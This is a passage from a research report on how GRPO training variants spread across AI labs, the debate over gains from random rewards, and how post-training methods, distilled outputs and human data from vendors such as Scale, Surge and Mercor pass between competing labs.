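| December 2025 | Ministral 3 | Mistral, France | GRPO |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, China | GRPO |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super | NVIDIA, United States | GRPO |
| 2026 | Rufus-Air | Amazon, United States | GSPO and GRPO |

Open-source training libraries helped new versions of GRPO spread. They let researchers switch algorithms by changing a line in a settings file. Pan traced the development histories of seven such libraries, including ByteDance's verl and Hugging Face's TRL. GSPO, Alibaba's modification of GRPO, was added to TRL three days after its paper appeared and is now in all seven. But of 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, only 37 had their methods added to any of these libraries.

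Among the 2025 papers that Pan compared, the included ones more often made small adjustments and tested them on large models. Of the included papers, 29% changed a coefficient, limit or weight in the existing formula, compared with 9% of the others, and 41% used models of 30 billion parameters or more, compared with 10% of the others. This may be one reason GRPO's basic structure has lasted while its details have changed so much.

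### The flaws and their repairs

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share of the penalty is 0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Among correct answers, short ones gain more per token. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the weaker penalty on long answers matters more.

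Liu and colleagues identified this flaw in March 2025. The formula may have caused part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation. It also reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

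Dividing by the standard deviation causes another distortion. If one of eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if four are correct, it is 0.5. The division therefore increases the harder problem's weight by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the easier one. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Wrong answers stopped getting longer, and the model's reasoning scores did not drop.

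The length problem predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's own formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length. Labs could have shared a length bias because they used similar code, even if no rater preferred long answers. Shared software can also remove such a bias, as when TRL made averaging over all tokens its default in August 2025 for everyone who kept the default settings.

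ByteDance's DAPO, also from March 2025, combines four changes to GRPO:

- Clip-higher raises the upper limit on ρ and leaves the lower one alone. With ε = 0.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual choices have little room to grow, and the model's answers can become too alike.
- Dynamic sampling discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and draws new prompts to replace them.
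- Token-level averaging divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, so that a token counts equally in a long answer and a short one.
- A special rule for overlong answers reduces the noise from answers that the length limit cuts off.

*λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that fixed weighting rules such as DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's only partly reduce length bias, and proposes learning the weights instead.

MiniMax introduced CISPO with its M1 model in June 2025. In GRPO, a token that passes its limit drops out of the update. CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps it in the update, so rare tokens that change the direction of the model's reasoning still affect training. According to Pan, MiniMax also tried clip-higher for M1 but didn't keep it.

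Alibaba's GSPO, from July 2025, replaces the separate ratio for each token with one for the whole answer:

> ρ = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1 / length)

Suppose one token in a 100-token answer becomes three times as probable and the others don't change. GRPO gives that token a ratio of 3, far outside the usual limits. GSPO gives the whole answer a ratio of 3^(1/100), or about 1.01. This helps most with mixture-of-experts models. They send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a small update can change a token's route and make its probability jump.

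More recent fixes address a software problem. Labs usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Pan found 48 reports of training failures in the libraries' public discussions, 12 of which named this mismatch. With Ring-1T, Ant Group introduced a method that leaves out tokens whose two probabilities differ too much, and NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

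### Is it still GRPO?

In 2026 the labs share a family of algorithms that compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The algorithms differ in how they average over tokens, where they set the limits, and whether they keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek and NVIDIA still use GRPO by name, while MiniMax kept CISPO for M2.

For the newest count, from October 2026, Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and looked for the modifications most common in the libraries. In the last column, a model that introduced a method counts as using it.

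| Modification | Introduced by | Libraries that include it, of 7 | Models whose reports state it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | ByteDance | 7 | 1 |
| GSPO | Alibaba | 7 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | ByteDance | 6 | 2 |
| Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab | 6 | 1 |
| CISPO | MiniMax | 6 | 2 |
| Leaving out mismatched tokens | Ant Group | 6 | 2 |
| Token-level averaging | ByteDance | 5 | 3 |

The libraries have much more in common than the models do. No modification in the table appears in more than three of the reports, although four reports describe removing the KL penalty. Pan didn't count plain GRPO. The sample contains no European lab, and it leaves out Qwen3 because the search covered only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. OpenAI's report on its open-weight gpt-oss models gives no detail about the algorithm.

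This variety makes it less likely that GRPO gives every lab's models the same length bias. Labs that average over all tokens have removed the original cause, and labs that add a length penalty may have reversed its effect. Models from a lab that copied the 2024 formula unchanged would still have the bias.

GRPO isn't the best choice for every task. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared algorithms for training models to answer questions by searching. Training with GRPO often collapsed, while PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE converged stably. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed one search step but worse on those that needed several.

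### Rewards at random

GRPO's reputation rests on rising test scores, many of which came from Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues showed that gains on these models can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Even rewards that went against the correct answers could improve Qwen models, but they often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

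Random rewards favor no answer over another on average, so it's odd that they teach a model anything. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Because the limit on ρ is proportional, a token at 50% probability can gain ten percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only a fifth of a point. They argue that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

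*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. It repeated the experiment and found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little benefit or even harm for Llama 3.1 8B. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time and the Llama model 3.8%. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that the gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

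Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that both explanations are incomplete. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too weak to serve as a learning signal, though clipping makes a model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain.

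Some of the apparent gain may come from how researchers prompted the model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with the bare question, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 0% with R1's. The 18-point gap between the first two is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Training that only gets a model used to its template could look like better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies.

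The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can help when training covers a narrow subject in which the model already tends to answer correctly, but that on a broad mix of prompts they reward many kinds of behavior and make the model worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the results of random-reward training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

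Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward or algorithm works. If a random reward can add 21 points, most of a new method's 25-point gain may come from the base model. A convincing test would include random rewards as a control, at least one other family of base models, and problems that appeared after the base model was trained. Liu and colleagues trained their best model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their point about dividing by length doesn't need such a test because it follows from the formula and holds for any model.

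The case for verifiable rewards doesn't depend on Qwen, because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's own base model and Olmo 3.1 from Ai2's. Clay and colleagues chose Olmo 3 for their experiments partly because its scores don't rise artificially under random rewards, so such an artificial rise is unlikely to explain Olmo's large gain in competition mathematics.

The Qwen results also suggest how different labs' models could come to share a bias. Training with random rewards, which reflect no one's preferences, still made one of the model's existing habits much more common. Two labs' models could therefore end up with the same exaggerated habit if they start from the same base model, even if the labs share no raters, preference data or reward model. If they start from different base models, the same algorithm could exaggerate a different habit in each.

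## How do post-training methods pass between competing labs?

Post-training methods pass between labs mostly through published papers and open software, often within six months. Labs also learn from rivals' former staff, shared vendors, public tests and the outputs of one another's models. The US and Chinese governments disagree about how much Chinese labs have learned from such outputs.

| Channel | Dated case | Delay |
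|---|---|---|
| Papers | DeepSeek's R1 report (January 2025), then Alibaba's Qwen3 (April) and Mistral's Magistral (June) | 3 to 5 months |
| Training libraries | Alibaba's GSPO paper (July 2025), then Hugging Face's TRL | 3 days |
| Staff | Meta's hiring from OpenAI and other labs (summer 2025) | Unknown |
| Vendors | Standard datasets on offer to several labs (2026) | Possibly none |
| Leaderboards | Meta's special version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena (April 2025) | None, since every lab sees the ranking at once |
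| Rivals' outputs | OpenAI's o1 (September 2024), then a Chinese university's training set (November) | 2 months |

These figures are rough because the gap between two releases includes the time the second lab needed to train its model, and that lab may have started work before the first release.

### Papers and software

R1 had the widest influence of any recent post-training paper. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Gibney in September 2025 that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have drawn on it in some way. Labs have also caught up quickly, and Lambert estimates that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

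A product can help rivals even if its maker publishes no method, because they learn from its release that something different is possible and then try to work out how. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made this point in an interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. OpenAI kept o1's algorithm secret, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both published reasoning models four months after o1's release.

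Open training libraries save other labs the work of turning a paper into code. ByteDance released DAPO in March 2025 with code built on its own library, verl, so anyone with enough computing power could run it immediately. The open libraries TRL and OpenRLHF do the same for many academic groups and smaller companies.

A lab's software can also influence its choice of base model. Chang and colleagues used Slime, a library from the group that released GLM-4.5, and chose GLM-4.5-Air-Base as the base for Amazon's model partly because it worked with their software. A popular library could therefore lead several labs to use the same base model and pick up whatever tendencies it has.

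### People and vendors

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab. They included Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and Hongyu Ren, who had led a post-training group at OpenAI. The notice for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, mentions "constant recruiting raids". Meta also tried to buy SSI. Sutskever told Patel that he refused, and that his co-founder was the only person to leave SSI for Meta.

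Outsiders can't see which methods recruits bring from competing labs, so there is no good estimate of how long a method takes to pass from one lab to another. It could be very short, because someone who has worked on a successful recipe also knows which ideas failed, and papers seldom report that.

Data vendors could pass on methods by selling one lab the kind of task that worked for another. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarizes Forbes reporting that vendors can offer standardized datasets to several buyers, and that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches. Labs take the risk of leaks seriously. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave the vendor Scale AI after Meta invested in it. Hackers can also access a vendor's data. ChinaTalk's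 *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warns that a breach at the vendor Mercor threatens American labs' advantage in specialized data.

### Leaderboards as a common target

Labs can also become more alike by aiming at the same tests. Sutskever told Patel that companies have teams building new RL environments, and he suspects these teams take inspiration from public benchmarks because they want good scores at launch. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models do better on tests than in real work.

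Public training data can also overlap with the tests. When Chang and colleagues screened their nine million SFT examples, they removed 3,321 that overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. All of them came from a single synthetic dataset. Any lab that used that dataset without such a filter would train its model on the same overlapping examples.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, which reflect the visitors' tastes as well as the models' skill. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked far lower. Labs that tune their models to win these votes rely on the same group of raters, even if they share no data vendor.

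### Training on a rival's outputs

The fastest way to learn from a rival's model is to train on its outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

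OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had proof DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

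In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, much as a reward model would. A lab that does this can pick up a rival model's preferences without copying its text.

In September 2026, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hide where requests come from. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but they describe these campaigns as malicious and as the core of the six companies' development strategy. They advise American labs to share information about suspected distillers and to subtly alter the answers those distillers receive.

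American labs' contracts restrict distillation. OpenAI's *Business Terms* give customers ownership of the model's output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models, with exceptions such as classifiers that the customer keeps private. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also forbid customers to train competing models, and AsiaOne reports that customers can do so only with permission. Breaking such a contract isn't necessarily a crime. AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is legal, though US officials have warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft.

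Chinese officials answered the charge at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026).

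The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models' answers. NVIDIA did so for Nemotron 3.5 and Amazon for Rufus-Air, but both used models whose developers had released the weights. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, stresses that a Western lab can legally learn from Moonshot's open Kimi models, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use.

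Training on another model's answers could also pass a bias through several labs. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3.5 partly on answers from Kimi K3. If the allegation is true, some of Claude's biases may have reached NVIDIA's model without NVIDIA using Claude.

### How much does distillation explain?

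A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security makes a weaker claim than the official, arguing that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone.

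In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert tries to estimate the effect. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had about 20 billion tokens, so that much data could meaningfully improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He points out that a stronger teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that reinforcement learning needs answers generated by the model being trained, which a rival's model can't supply. He concludes that distillation helps but isn't crucial.

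Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the large gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and that distilled data mostly provides a starting point. That starting point can still matter a great deal because, as the film quotation experiment showed, a model can't learn from an all-or-nothing reward that it never earns. A few thousand good examples from a rival could make reinforcement learning work on a task where it would otherwise fail.

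Most of those making these arguments have a stake in them. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and competes with the labs it accuses. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, and Beren works at Zyphra, which also distills from other models.

The case against the original R1 is weaker than the case against later models. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after R1's release in January, so at most they could have helped with later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time to train R1.

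DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Gibney that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications can't establish whether DeepSeek used them.

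Distillation has probably saved some Chinese labs considerable time, especially on coding agents, where Anthropic reports the heaviest use. The evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason they caught up. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused labs can do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would temporarily set back some labs and hurt independent ones most.

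### Copying or independent invention?

Two labs that face the same problem and have read the same papers may find the same solution. DeepSeek and Moonshot both replaced the value model with a group average when they trained R1 and Kimi k1.5. They published the two reports in the same week, so neither could have taken the method from the other's report. Wouter Kool and colleagues had described a similar baseline in 2019, and o1 had given both labs a reason to try large-scale reinforcement learning.

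A similarity is good evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely without copying. Suppose labs share a sensible design choice 90% of the time when one copies the other, and 60% of the time when they work independently. Finding the choice in both labs multiplies the odds of copying by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If they would share a strange mistake 50% of the time after copying and 1% of the time otherwise, finding that mistake in both multiplies the odds by 50.

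Identical code is therefore strong evidence, especially if it contains the same arbitrary choices. Shared errors vary in strength as evidence, because programmers could have made some of them independently, such as the answer-length mistake in PPO. The many ChatGPT conversations on the web could also explain why DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024.

Timing is better for ruling out copying than for proving it, because a model can't learn from one that doesn't exist yet. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours of a rival's release is an exception, since such a sudden change in traffic is hard to explain as coincidence. Staff profiles can also help. Anthropic says that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees. But Latent Space cautions that it's hard to tell from API traffic whether a customer intends to train a model.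 Someone testing Claude or building a product with it might send similar requests.

### What labs keep secret, and where they differ

Labs that publish their algorithms often withhold their training tasks, data proportions and reward models. Chang and colleagues say reports also rarely describe the engineering that makes training work, such as formatting conversations consistently across stages and running reliable sandboxes for long agent tasks. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was a likely reason for Google's change.

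Labs have the most room to differ in these hidden parts. Sutskever told Patel that pretrained models are "pretty much the same" because they learn from the same data, and that differences start to emerge in reinforcement learning and post-training, where each lab designs its own tasks. Two labs can share an algorithm such as GRPO and still train one model mainly to write software and the other to search the web. The large gaps between Rufus-Air, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which share a base model, support his claim.

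Sutskever's claim about pretraining is too strong, though. Qwen2.5-Math responded to random rewards differently from Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so the models already differed before RL began. And if he is right that labs design RL tasks with the same benchmarks in mind, post-training will also make their models more alike in the skills those benchmarks measure. He also expects the labs' technical approaches to converge eventually.

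## Who supplies human data to the labs, and what do customers of one vendor share?

A few American companies supply most of the human data that AI labs buy, and the largest labs use several of these vendors at once. Two labs with the same vendor may get work from some of the same people, under the same quality checks. They get the same data only if the vendor sells both the same product. Vendors sell some datasets and RL environments (simulated tasks with tools and an automatic grader) to several buyers, but labs can also pay for exclusive ones or order work done to their own instructions.

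### The vendors and their customers

Labs seldom name their suppliers. Some of the firmest evidence comes from OpenAI's older research papers. OpenAI found InstructGPT's labelers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and it worked with Surge AI in 2021 to collect GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

Scale recruited workers through a platform called Remotasks, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry. Surge's equivalent, Data Annotation Tech, was smaller and more selective, with tighter quality controls and better pay, at around $30 an hour. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge reached $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, compared with a reported $870 million for Scale. Sacra attributes the growth mainly to about a dozen frontier labs, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Contrary Research reports that Surge has contracts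 with a majority of the most valuable labs.

Several newer vendors began in recruitment. Mercor started in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with technology companies, and switched to supplying professionals to produce training data when AI developers kept asking for them. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's AI training business now takes in nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. Turing, which used to place software engineers, was a key supplier of coding data to OpenAI by March 2025, according to TechCrunch.

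In the table, "confirmed" means the vendor or the customer has acknowledged the link, "reported" means journalists or analysts describe it, and "inferred" means an outside firm believes it exists.

| Vendor | Customer | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | OpenAI | 2022 to 2025 | Confirmed |
| Scale AI | Google | Until 2025 | Reported |
| Scale AI | Meta | Part-owner since June 2025 | Confirmed |
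| Surge AI | OpenAI | 2021 | Confirmed |
| Surge AI | Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta | 2024 | Reported |
| Surge AI | Moonshot, Z.ai | By January 2026 | Inferred |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | First half of 2026 | Reported, from Mercor's statements to investors |
| Mercor | Meta | Until a pause in spring 2026 | Confirmed |
| Mercor | Alibaba | November 2026 | Reported |
| Turing | OpenAI | March 2025 | Reported |
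| Handshake | OpenAI | January 2026 | Reported |
| AfterQuery | Chinese labs, unnamed | August 2026 | Reported |

OpenAI is listed with five vendors and Meta with three. Labs can hardly avoid sharing vendors because the human-data market is so concentrated. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market.

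### Rivals leave Scale

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab. Google, Scale's largest customer, had intended to pay it about $200 million that year but soon planned to leave. Reuters reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale but said it had started before the deal. In July, Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

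Buteau concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells. Rivals had good reason to fear leaks, because a vendor can learn from a lab's order what the lab's model does badly, what the lab counts as a good answer, and perhaps what it plans to launch next.

A lab that moved its orders from Scale to Surge or Mercor could still have shared a vendor with Meta. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers in Meta's new lab were also using both companies, even though Meta owned nearly half of Scale.

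### Mercor's growth and the March 2026 breach

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of this came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

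The $614 million is gross revenue, and about two-thirds of it goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026) of The Information's reporting. That would be around $410 million in six months. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects to depend less on the labs over time, with foundation-model companies bringing in less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

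In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people and investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Wired reported that the hackers might have obtained details of how some labs train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a company spokesman confirmed, and had not resumed it by late July.

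Mercor kept growing after the breach. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that designs RL environments and that Mercor's chief executive had backed, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

Plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed the breach also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. One of Mercor's selling points is its access to people who know how other companies work. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* explains that established companies don't want to give labs the data to automate their work, so labs pay former employees who know how it is done.

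### What Chinese labs buy

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026, that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. This is a rough figure from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labeling in general, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. The average is about $83 million per lab, well below the $200 million that Google had planned to spend with Scale alone in 2025.

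*The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk on the Forbes report, says that AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers and that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, has travelled to China to meet lab executives. Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose customers. Scale turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

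ChinaTalk followed in November with an investigation that named nine vendors in connection with Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The strength of the evidence and the type of work varied by vendor. ChinaTalk said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence on Surge is less direct. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that it thought Surge was selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that those environments had done much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

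Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since confirmed that the company has Chinese customers. The founders of competitors Micro1 and Scale had attacked Mercor over these sales, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes article from December 2026. Foody denied that Mercor was helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and said Chinese customers accounted for less than 1% of revenue. The earlier 2% figure may cover a different period. At the annualized revenue of $2 billion that Mercor had reached in June, either percentage would mean at most $40 million a year, less than a tenth of Forbes's total. But Mercor's sales to China may grow, because it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training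 Data Grows*).

On a tour of Chinese labs in spring 2026, Lambert heard that they build their reinforcement learning data rather than buy it (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the figure of $500 million a year, but both accounts could be partly right. A lab might buy human labels and a few environments from American vendors and still make most of its training tasks itself.

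Dagher wants the US government to ban direct sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that such limits would damage American open-source work, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. If a ban worked, American and Chinese labs would share fewer vendors, though both could still use public datasets.

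### One job, from order to delivery

When a lab's model does something badly, the lab sends the vendor instructions that describe the problem and what a good answer looks like. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had left many project documents open to anyone with the link. They included manuals, marked confidential by Google, that explained what was wrong with its Bard chatbot and how contractors should fix it. Other documents covered speech samples for Meta and conversations on a wide range of topics for xAI.

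The vendor then looks for people. Katya, a former content marketer who lost work to ChatGPT, describes the process in 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). She clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which took her to Mercor. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. Mercor later offered her a job on condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

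Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed rubric, which is a list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred only to "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training.

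An RL environment needs more preparation because the vendor has to build the software the agent acts in, the tasks, and the programs that check whether the agent succeeded. According to Dagher, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years of experience on average for one evaluation suite, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

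After delivery, the lab trains its model on the data, finds out what the model still can't do, and orders more. It can also stop a project without warning. Katya's project paused two days after she started and ended within about a week. Mercor soon offered her another, scoring real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The introductory call began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

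### From the same vendor to the same data

Katya's two jobs may have been for rival labs or for the same one. Either way, one person's judgement went into two datasets within a few weeks. How often this happens depends mostly on how many people could do the work. If a vendor picks two teams at random from the same pool, the number of people it should expect in both is

> shared workers = (size of team 1 × size of team 2) / size of the pool

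About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week. Two teams of 300 drawn at random from this pool would have about three people in common, or 1% of each team. If both teams needed lawyers and only 600 were available, they would share about 150 people, or half of each team. The overlap would be larger if the vendor kept rehiring its best workers. Labs that need rare experts are therefore more likely to rely on the same people, who could also sign up with more than one vendor.

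Two teams of workers with no members in common may still pick up the same habits from their vendor, because the vendor decides how to recruit, what to pay, how long a task should take and who reviews it. If reviewers tend to send back short answers, workers on every project will learn to write long ones. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that the main difficulty is maintaining quality while growing, and that experts are not that hard to find but are hard to manage. A vendor that has solved this problem for one client has good reason to reuse the solution for the next.

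In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Mercor's lab and business customers "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure", and that what Mercor learns from one group improves its work for the other. This is a sales pitch, and it describes what labs share with ordinary businesses rather than what they share with each other. But it would be odd if Mercor kept separate experts and methods for each lab.

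Clients' instructions can make the data from one vendor differ between customers. Google, Meta and xAI asked Scale for quite different things, and a habit shared by its workers may not show up in the data if a client has an explicit rule against it. For example, a worker's preference for long answers may be absent from the data of a lab that tells raters to penalize padding, but common in the data of a lab that says nothing about length. Two labs can also independently write similar instructions, in which case the vendor isn't the cause of the resulting similarity in their data.

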